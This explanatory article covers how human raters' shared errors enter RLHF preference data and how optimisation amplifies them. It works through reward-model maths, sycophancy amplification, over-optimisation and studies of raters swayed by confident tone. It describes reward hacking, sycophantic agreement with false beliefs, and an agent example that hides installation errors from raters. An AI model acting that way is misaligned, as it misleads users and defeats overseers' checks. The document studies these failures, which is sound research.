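# How weaknesses of human raters enter preference data, and how trained models exploit them

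## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce output that people judge to be good. Language models first learn to predict the next word in text from the internet, and a model with only that training often ignores instructions or makes up facts. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers pay workers, called raters, to compare models' answers. They then train a second model to predict which answers raters will prefer, and train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

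An influential early case of training on human ratings is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should have kept to a supplied text, InstructGPT models invented material about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Ratings therefore carry information about quality, but they also carry the raters' mistakes, and training passes both on to the model.

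### One rating task

Suppose a user writes that you should tilt your head back during a nosebleed and asks the model to confirm it. A rater has ten minutes to compare two answers. Answer A corrects the user in two sentences, saying to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose for about ten minutes. Answer B confirms the belief in four friendly paragraphs and confidently explains how tilting the head slows the blood. The guideline tells the rater to prefer the more helpful and truthful answer and to mark down flattery. But the rater learned as a child to tilt the head back, finds B thorough, and picks it.

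The task is invented, but its details are based on real rating work. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* lists the steps: the rater sums up in one sentence what the user wants, compares four answers, notes at least three points on which they meet or miss the expected behaviour, and gives each answer a mark from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). On timing, Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a press report in which a rater for Google describes doing dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each.

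### From choices to a reward model

In the simplest case, the rater's choice is stored as a record with three fields: the prompt, the answer that won and the answer that lost. A collection of these records is called preference data. The record doesn't include the childhood lesson about nosebleeds, and it usually doesn't include how sure the rater was. Some developers do ask how strong the preference is. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but the training still reduced each mark to a winner and a loser. Lambert also points out that the winner is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and both answers may be wrong.

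To get more comparisons out of each reading, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They did this for about 33,000 training prompts. Any two raters agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The next step turns the records into a number. A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been swapped for one that outputs a single score, r, for an answer to a prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for paired comparisons:

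P(rater prefers B to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Solving the formula for the gap between two scores gives the natural logarithm of the odds. If 80% of raters would pick B, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split means a gap of zero, and a 99% preference means a gap of about 4.6.

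Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If four raters in five pick B over A, this average is lowest when the model scores B 1.39 above A. At that gap, each rater who picks B adds a loss of 0.22, and each who picks A adds 1.61. A data set rarely holds a hundred judgements of one pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence across prompts by learning to score the features associated with winning. Random rater errors pull the gap between two answers towards zero, but an error that many raters make in the same direction can give it the wrong sign, as with the nosebleed.

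The scores have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the gaps between them. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention at the average score of answers their raters had written. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably choose the answer over most alternatives.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict raters' choices. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models learned something the raters have in common. The result doesn't show whether this is good judgement or shared error, since both would carry over to the fifth group equally well.

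A rating can stand for the designers' judgement rather than the rater's own. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes this as "extension", because the raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could read. On that view, a rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, even if other people would agree with the rater.

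### From a reward model to a changed policy

The language model being trained is called the policy, and the version that enters RLHF is the base policy. In each round, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage carried no human labels, and the reward model's scores took the place of human ratings. Developers can then collect new human comparisons of the updated policy's answers and repeat the cycle. Lambert considers data from a closely related model particularly valuable for this.

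Left to itself, such training can push the policy towards text unlike anything raters have seen, where the reward model's scores mean little. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) by charging the policy for drifting from its starting point. InstructGPT's training used the same device. Apart from an optional term that protects general language skills, the quantity it maximised, on average over prompts x and answers y, was:

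r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_base(y | x) is the same probability under the base policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base policy. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is why the penalty is called the KL penalty.

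If β = 0.1, an answer that the policy has become ten times as likely to give as the base policy incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. This is much smaller than the 1.39 by which the wrong nosebleed answer outscores the right one. A larger β would keep the policy closer to the base policy, but would also lose some of the improvements that raters correctly rewarded. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is the same for a drift towards accuracy as for an equally large drift towards flattery.

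Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without changing the policy. The system draws N answers to a prompt, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose the base policy endorses the nosebleed myth in one answer out of ten and the reward model scores those answers highest. With N = 16, the chance of selecting an answer that endorses the myth is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Selection also moves the output away from the base policy, by a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 for N = 16. The same measure applies to training, so the two can be compared by optimisation pressure, meaning how far each pushes output towards answers with high learned reward. Under enough pressure, a small shared error can cause a large change in behaviour.

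### Quality, approval and reward

Three quantities have now appeared, and much of the trouble with RLHF comes from treating them as one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, keep them apart with separate symbols:

- True quality (R*) is what developers want, such as a correct answer or a program that works. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, and so costs too much to do for every training example.
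- Rater approval (R^human) is what individual people say when asked, typically against the clock.
- Learned reward (R^train) is the automatic stand-in for rater approval that the policy trains on, usually the output of a reward model.

In the nosebleed task A has the higher true quality, and B has the higher approval and, after training, the higher learned reward.

A learned reward can closely match what people approve and still be a mediocre guide to what is correct. Wen and colleagues compared reward, human approval and correctness for computer programs. In a pilot, their human judges checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers built a learned reward that gave credit for passing the two easiest tests of each benchmark problem, which had 34 tests on average. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one judge's verdicts correlated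 with another's (0.63). Correctness, defined as passing every test, correlated with the judges' verdicts at only 0.49.

Some rating projects assess only part of a reply's quality. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, raters on Project Lily judge whether a reply answers the question and avoids faults such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy), but they do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Other teams may well check the facts, but a 7 from this project is mainly evidence that the rater approved of the reply.

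Because there are three quantities, a policy can go wrong in two places. It can raise the learned reward with output that any person would reject. Wen and colleagues describe an older summarisation system trained to maximise ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a reference summary. It produced high-scoring summaries that people could barely read. Such failures are comparatively easy to catch because a person can spot them by reading the output.

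Human checks miss the other failure. If rhetoric sways raters, a reward model that imitates them will score rhetoric highly, and a policy trained on those scores will produce more of it. The same rhetoric may then sway the people who check the finished model, in which case learned reward and human approval both rise while true quality stays the same. Wen and colleagues expect this failure to be harder for a policy to learn, because training exposes the policy to the reward model's scores and never directly to the checkers' verdicts, so a trick that raises the scores must also work on the checkers. It is also more dangerous, because the usual safeguard is a human check, and the checkers would see an improvement.

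Both failures count as reward hacking, which means raising the learned reward without raising true quality. Neither "hacking" nor "exploiting" requires the model to have a plan. Early in training, the policy answers questions like the nosebleed one in various ways, partly by chance. Answers that go along with the user score somewhat higher, so each update makes such answers more likely. The update depends on an answer's score, not on why it got that score. In this sense, a policy exploits a weakness of raters when training has made some kind of output more common because the weakness earned it a high score. Other evidence is needed to determine whether the model also represents the rater's ignorance or has anything like an aim to deceive.

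### Paid raters and voting users

Some feedback comes from users rather than paid raters. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and let them choose. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, lets visitors put a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that products differ in whether these user ratings feed into training or only serve to compare models. One of the reward models in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, for example, learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

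Raters and users make different kinds of mistakes. A rater follows a guideline, and someone may check the result, but the rater did not ask the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had to guess what a user meant from the prompt alone. A user knows what they meant but follows no guideline, and often asked because they did not know the answer. A user who believes in tilting the head back is also unlikely to vote against an answer that agrees. Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to InstructGPT co-author John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The concern is that combining the roles encourages sycophancy. Separating them is harder in long conversations, which need a quick choice at each turn to continue.

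### Human ratings in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. For mathematics and code, a program can check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. An AI judge then marks the answer on each criterion, and the marks are combined into a score.

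Neither checks on the final result nor rubrics remove people from the process. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that a check on the final result leaves open how much to reward style or length. *C2* (2026) reports that most methods take rubrics from human raters or proprietary models, and largely assume that the rubrics are correct. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project to train AI agents in handling personal information, two to six people per prompt (the median is two) compared a pair of answers, marked leaks and omissions, and explained their choice in writing. One version shows these judgements to an AI judge while it scores new answers. Another trains the judge on them first, so that it can score without seeing them. In both versions an AI supplies the reward, but an error that the raters share can still affect it.

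Direct rating also continues on a large scale. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026). Some of these contractors review the work of others. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, and International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that Google has disclosed a similar process.

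Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Headcounts show that companies still pay for human judgement, but not how much weight it has in the reward.

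## Theory: why optimisation magnifies some rater errors and not others

### Random error and shared error

Suppose 80% of raters would prefer the correct one of two answers, and slips unrelated to the answers, such as clicks on the wrong button, flip 20% of the labels. The correct answer then wins in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the records. If a share p of raters prefers an answer and slips flip a share e of the labels, the answer wins in a share ½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2e) of the records. Random flips pull every preference towards an even split, but they reverse one only if they affect more than half of the labels. Collecting more labels also corrects much of the error. A majority vote of three labels picks the correct answer 76% of the time, and a vote of eleven picks it 90% of the time.

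Extra labels make a shared error worse. Suppose each rater, judging independently, prefers a flattering answer to a correct one 60% of the time. A majority vote of three raters picks the flattering answer 65% of the time, a vote of 11 about 75% and a vote of 101 about 98%. Voting averages out the random variation in individual judgments, and the correct answer won only because of that variation.

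In a reward model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of raters' choices. The random flips in the first example shrink this gap from 1.39 to 0.75, and such flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. Flipping 20% of labels cuts the gap for a 99% preference by about 70%, from 4.6 to 1.35, but cuts the gap for a 60% preference by only about 40%, from 0.41 to 0.24. Careless labelling therefore weakens the penalty for blatant faults, which almost every rater notices, more than it weakens the reward for flattery, for which raters share a mild preference.

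### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

How much a shared error matters depends on what training does with the gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact formula for how optimising a fixed learned reward changes the frequency of a behaviour in the policy's answers. The paper focuses on a narrow form of sycophancy, which is agreement with a false belief that the user's prompt reveals.

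The formulas below start from the same objective as InstructGPT's training, reward minus a KL penalty, but with 1/β instead of β as the penalty's coefficient. A larger β therefore means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That is only possible if r(x, y) − (1/β) · log( π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ) has the same value for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives:

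π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the answers the base policy could already give, and the weight grows exponentially with the reward.

Now let g be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't, and let E stand for an average over the base policy's answers. The behaviour's rate before training is E[g]. Its rate after training is E[g · e^(βr)] / Z. Since Z is itself E[e^(βr)], subtracting one rate from the other gives:

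change in rate = ( E[g · e^(βr)] − E[g] · E[e^(βr)] ) / Z = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the covariance, Cov, is positive, meaning that among the base policy's own answers, those that show the behaviour tend to have larger values of e^(βr) than those that don't. Rater errors matter if they make the reward rise or fall with some feature of the answers. With enough data, misclicks don't do this.

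For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't show, the formula has a simpler form. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that show it, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) among answers with and without it. Then:

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀

Training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀. Shapira and colleagues use this ratio to calculate how large a penalty on agreement would cancel the rise.

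When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β · Cov(g, r). With two groups, this equals β · p(1 − p) times the difference between their average rewards, so the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average. If the average learned reward is higher for answers that endorse a user's false belief than for answers that correct it, the reward model has a reward tilt, and weak optimisation will make the policy more sycophantic.

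Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 drafts all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Any of the N drafts could be the winner, and the result is:

change in rate = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here only an answer's rank matters, because selection ignores the margin by which the best draft beats the others.

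### A worked example

Suppose the base policy agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. Suppose also that the learned reward depends only on whether an answer agrees or corrects. The reward gap between the two kinds of answer is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and training multiplies them by m₁/m₀ = 1.5^β.

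Best-of-N needs a separate calculation because the proof of the covariance formula assumes that no two drafts have the same reward, and here there are only two reward levels. Best-of-N returns a correction only if all N drafts are corrections, which happens with probability 0.7^N.

| Optimisation pressure | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 30% |
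| Training, β = 1 | 39% |
| Training, β = 3 | 59% |
| Training, β = 5 | 76% |
| Best of 4 | 76% |
| Best of 16 | 99.7% |

At β = 5 the policy is already more one-sided than the raters. A KL coefficient of 0.1 in the older notation corresponds to β = 10, where agreement reaches 96%. The weak-pressure approximation works well at β = 1, where it gives 38.5% and the exact value is 39.1%, but it fails at β = 10, where it gives an impossible value of 115%.

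The size of the raters' bias affects the result of training but not of best-of-16. If raters preferred agreement only 51% of the time, training at β = 5 would raise agreement from 30% to 34%. Best-of-16 would still return an agreeing answer 99.7% of the time, because even a slight preference for agreement ranks every agreeing answer above every correction.

That last figure depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else affects the reward. Real reward models also score length, clarity, tone and many other qualities. Suppose these add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1, with the same distribution for agreeing and correcting answers. Best-of-16 then raises agreement from 30% to only a little under half, because a well-written correction often outscores a clumsy endorsement. The same variation has no effect on training at a fixed β, because it multiplies m₁ and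 m₀ by the same factor, which cancels out of their ratio. Other qualities can therefore weaken the effect of a mild bias in best-of-N selection without weakening it in training.

### From rater bias to reward tilt

Optimisation only magnifies a tilt already in the reward, so Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt back to the raters. For a given prompt, they pair each agreeing answer with each correcting answer and take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. Their measure of rater bias, B, is the average of these log-odds over pairs drawn from the base policy. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, don't count towards B because they don't show which kind of answer raters favour.

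If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, its score for one response minus its score for another equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first. Averaging over all mixed pairs then gives a reward tilt equal to B. In the worked example, every mixed pair has log-odds of ln 1.5, so B and the tilt are both about 0.41.

This bias follows the user's stance rather than any particular opinion. If raters lean towards whichever side the user has taken, B can be positive for prompts on both sides of an issue. Including equal numbers of prompts from each side therefore doesn't remove the bias.

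Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations of why raters might favour answers that agree with the user. A rater may find agreement kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief, like the rater in the nosebleed task. If the second explanation accounts for much of the bias, the bias should be worst where the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because the prompt then contains the rater's own beliefs. They conjecture this but don't test it. If it holds, developers have a reason to assign the two tasks to different people.

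The Bradley-Terry formula requires odds to multiply along a chain. If raters prefer X to Y by 2 to 1, and Y to Z by 2 to 1, they must prefer X to Z by 4 to 1. People's preferences can break this rule, for instance when they judge one pair mainly on tone and another mainly on accuracy. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32, a clear bias towards agreement, yet the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07, slightly towards correction.

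They also prove how large the bias must be for a tilt towards agreement to follow anyway. If all real and predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions for those pairs are off by ε on average, then the tilt is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With B at 0.41 and δ at 0.1, this guarantees a positive tilt only if the predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. With larger errors, a tilt is possible but not guaranteed.

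### Rare answers and extreme rewards

If the base policy almost never agrees with false beliefs, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero and training raises the rate of agreement by only a small amount. For example, if the policy agrees in one of every thousand answers and the reward gap is again ln 1.5, training at β = 5 raises the rate from 0.1% to about 0.8%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplification.

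That conclusion holds only under moderate optimisation pressure. Training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by the same factor however rare the behaviour is, and at β = 20 the same policy would agree with the false belief 77% of the time. In this idealised account, the only behaviours too rare for training to amplify are those the base policy never shows.

The average reward can also be a poor guide to the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the learned reward is higher, on average, for corrections. To put numbers on their construction, suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so reckless that only 1% of raters choose it. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. If the base rate of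 agreement is 30%, agreement falls below that rate when β is less than about 0.1. At higher β it rises above the base rate, because training makes the reckless answers rarer and the mild ones more common. At β = 5 it reaches 75%, almost as much as in the original example.

A few extremely high rewards can reverse the direction too. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually charming. Agreement drops from 30% to 16% at β = 1, recovers to 23% at β = 2 and jumps to 64% at β = 3. As β rises, the exponential gives the rare charming answers more weight, until they outweigh all the others. A developer who tested this reward only under weak optimisation would conclude that it discourages sycophancy. The effect can also favour accuracy. In Shapira and colleagues' own version, rare corrections with very high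 scores eventually reverse a rise in agreement.

### Over-optimisation without rater error

The covariance formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and the link from B to the reward assumes unlimited comparisons. In real systems, developers stop training early and reward models learn from limited data, so the two results predict the direction of a change better than its size. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested the direction, after measuring a positive tilt on roughly 30–40% of their test prompts.

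With limited data, reward models also make mistakes that no rater made. Optimising a policy hard against such a model can keep raising the learned reward while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect without human raters. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, replaced the raters and always chose the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these choices, optimised policies against those models, and treated the large model's score as true quality.

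True quality first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues found that it followed a simple curve, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy and a and b are constants:

true quality = d(a − b · d)

Quality on this curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning was d(a − b · log d), which bends down more slowly. More data and larger reward models both improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

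Gao and colleagues also worked out what random error in a reward would do. Suppose the learned reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The fraction of any gain in learned reward that reflects true quality is then Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Such noise slows improvement but can never make quality fall. Since quality did fall in their experiments, either the noise had a different distribution or the reward models' errors were related to features of the answers that optimisation could select for. This distinction resembles the one between raters' slips and their shared biases, but here the errors arise inside the reward model. So a decline in quality under heavy optimisation does not by itself show that the raters were at fault.

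The KL penalty gave little protection in these experiments. Quality at a given distance from the base policy was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy than best-of-N for a similar gain. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure of optimisation pressure within one method, but a poor way to compare the two.

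Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on the preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, with GPT-4 judging quality, these algorithms' results follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

More recent work has added the amount of data to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward can't exceed:

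σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed from the base policy, M is the number of comparisons, and q is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. A policy that stays within K of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the data can't support a choice better than the best of the roughly 2qM that suit the prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation brings no more gain and may do harm.

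Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. Leaving q aside, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M and raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Random Bradley-Terry label noise changes a constant in the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee, but not the form of the law. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

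These labels again came from a large reward model, not from people, and any noise in them was random. This set-up cannot include an error that raters share, because it defines true reward as what the labels reflect. If most raters prefer flattery, a larger data set from the same raters will only capture that preference more accurately.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Careful raters can share an error too, if they all lack the same information. For example, a ChatGPT user can give a thumbs-up to an answer without seeing the web pages the model based it on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who reason sensibly about what they see but don't see everything the model saw.

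In their model, the rater looks at a record of the work, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the rating as if the rater had seen everything. The learned reward therefore measures the work's apparent value, and training selects the policy whose work looks best to the rater.

Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF can select the wrong policy in two ways. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average amount by which raters overestimate its work minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. If RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, this difference must be larger for the selected policy. Raters must therefore either overestimate the selected policy more than the best one, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less,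 which they call overjustification. A policy that overjustifies gives up real value to make its good work visible, like a doctoral student who spends a whole supervision meeting on last week's results and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main example is an agent that installs software. It has to install graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. Success with CUDA adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. Raters see only the log. The agent can discard error messages by adding a few characters to the command, so that a failed installation doesn't show up in the log. Raters consider a hidden failure r points worse than an open one.

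When the log ends after the drivers, a rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or failed at the next step and hid it. Let h be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The apparent value of the work is 1 − h(5 + r), whereas a failure in plain view is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever:

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so even a rater who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure will reward hiding errors. Suppose also that CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that leaves errors visible has a true value of 3.5 points. An agent that hides them has a true value of 3 but an apparent value of 4.5, so RLHF selects it.

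More suspicion from raters doesn't always help. If CUDA is very likely to fail, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a highly suspicious rater will take the resulting short log as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF then favours overjustification, where the agent attempts the CUDA installation anyway, in full view of the rater.

A second example shows that there may be no right level of trust. The agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log shows nothing when NumPy installs successfully, and raters dislike the long log that would confirm it. Raters want a quiet installation. Suppose it succeeds half the time and the long log loses the agent 1 point. If raters read silence as success with a probability above 30%, RLHF selects an agent that skips NumPy and still gets credit for installing it. Below 30%, it selects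 an agent that produces the long log. RLHF never selects the quiet installation, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log as a successful installation without the risk of a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training on the choices of a simulated rater. The CUDA results matched the theory exactly, and the NumPy results matched in all but four cases. These tests confirm the algebra but don't measure how often similar failures happen in real rating work. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, that each course of events always produces the same record, and that a single rater weighs every possible explanation. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions about the rater unrealistic but generous, and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem also sets no minimum size for either failure. The half-point loss in the CUDA example comes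 from the values chosen for it.

Lang and colleagues show that building the rater's limited view into the training works in some cases but not in others, even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes. In the NumPy example, the developer can then recover the true values from the ratings. This is impossible in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. However many ratings the developer collects, they can't tell whether raters value the two differently. A reward that greatly favours suppressing errors would fit the ratings just as well as the correct one.

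## Experiments on raters: what sways a judgement

A policy can raise its score by exploiting raters' mistakes only if many raters make the same mistake and that mistake depends on a feature of the answer that training can make more or less common. Experiments can test for both conditions by changing one feature of an answer and comparing the ratings.

### Confident and complicated language

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They recruited raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and unsure, to use complex language, or to use very simple language. A fifth set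 of outputs had no such instruction. One group of raters marked errors in the 1,500 outputs and was advised to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Another group scored overall quality from 1 to 5.

Changing the tone can also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the three researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The rates below exclude cases where the model refused the task.

| Tone of the output | Outputs in which raters marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
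|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive outputs contained the most factual errors, but raters judged them to contain the fewest. Raters marked errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious outputs, but at only 9% in assertive ones. They also missed more misrepresentations of the source text in assertive outputs, marking 2.6% where the researchers marked 19.3%.

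If the 300 outputs were spread evenly, the researchers read about 60 for each version, and each error rate is based on about 15 errors at most. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance.

Tone also affected overall quality scores, mainly by lowering them when outputs were cautious. Assertive outputs averaged 3.84, outputs with no tone instruction 3.75 and cautious ones 2.95. The models' default tone was already fairly assertive, so asking for more assertiveness made little difference. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which may account for part of the drop in scores. Under that instruction, models were told to write as if they didn't know the topic, so the result shows that raters dislike blanket hedging. They might react differently to an answer that expresses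 doubt only where it is justified.

Complicated language had a weaker effect. Raters scored complex outputs 3.86 and outputs written as if for a child 3.25. But they marked factual errors at about the same rate in both (4.4% and 5.1%), and the researchers found errors somewhat less often in the complex outputs (18.6% against 25.0%), so raters may have had a good reason to prefer them. Complexity can raise a score, but these results give no sign that it makes factual errors harder to spot, as confidence does.

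A policy could exploit raters' weakness for confidence. Confidence biases their judgements in a clear direction, and a one-sentence instruction can change a model's tone, so training can too. Hosking and colleagues found a hint that it does. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. They call this preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

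### What an overall score leaves out

Most preference data records a single overall verdict. To find out what influences such verdicts, Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters look for ten kinds of error in 900 outputs while another group scored the same outputs for quality by whatever criteria they liked. They estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowers the score by 0.95 points out of 5, a factual error by 0.35, and misrepresenting the supplied text by 0.21.

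On these figures, a model that lacks the answer does better by guessing than by declining, even if raters catch the mistake. If they miss it, the penalty for guessing is probably even smaller. Training can exploit this weakness too, because a policy fully controls whether it answers.

Even when raters judge accuracy separately, an answer's other flaws can affect their judgement. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a proper answer with an answer to a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time, but they also marked more factual errors in it, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence how they judge the details. If so, a policy that makes a good first impression will also seem more accurate.

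The rating form affects the verdict. When raters checked an answer for errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed nearly every kind of error more closely than the scores of raters who had no checklist. Hosking and colleagues think the checklist primed raters to pay more attention to the errors it named. The same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so part of the difference may simply come from their trying to be consistent. A policy can't choose the form, so it can't exploit priming directly, but a developer who changes the form changes which features of an answer earn a reward.

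### Answers that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy in personal advice, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

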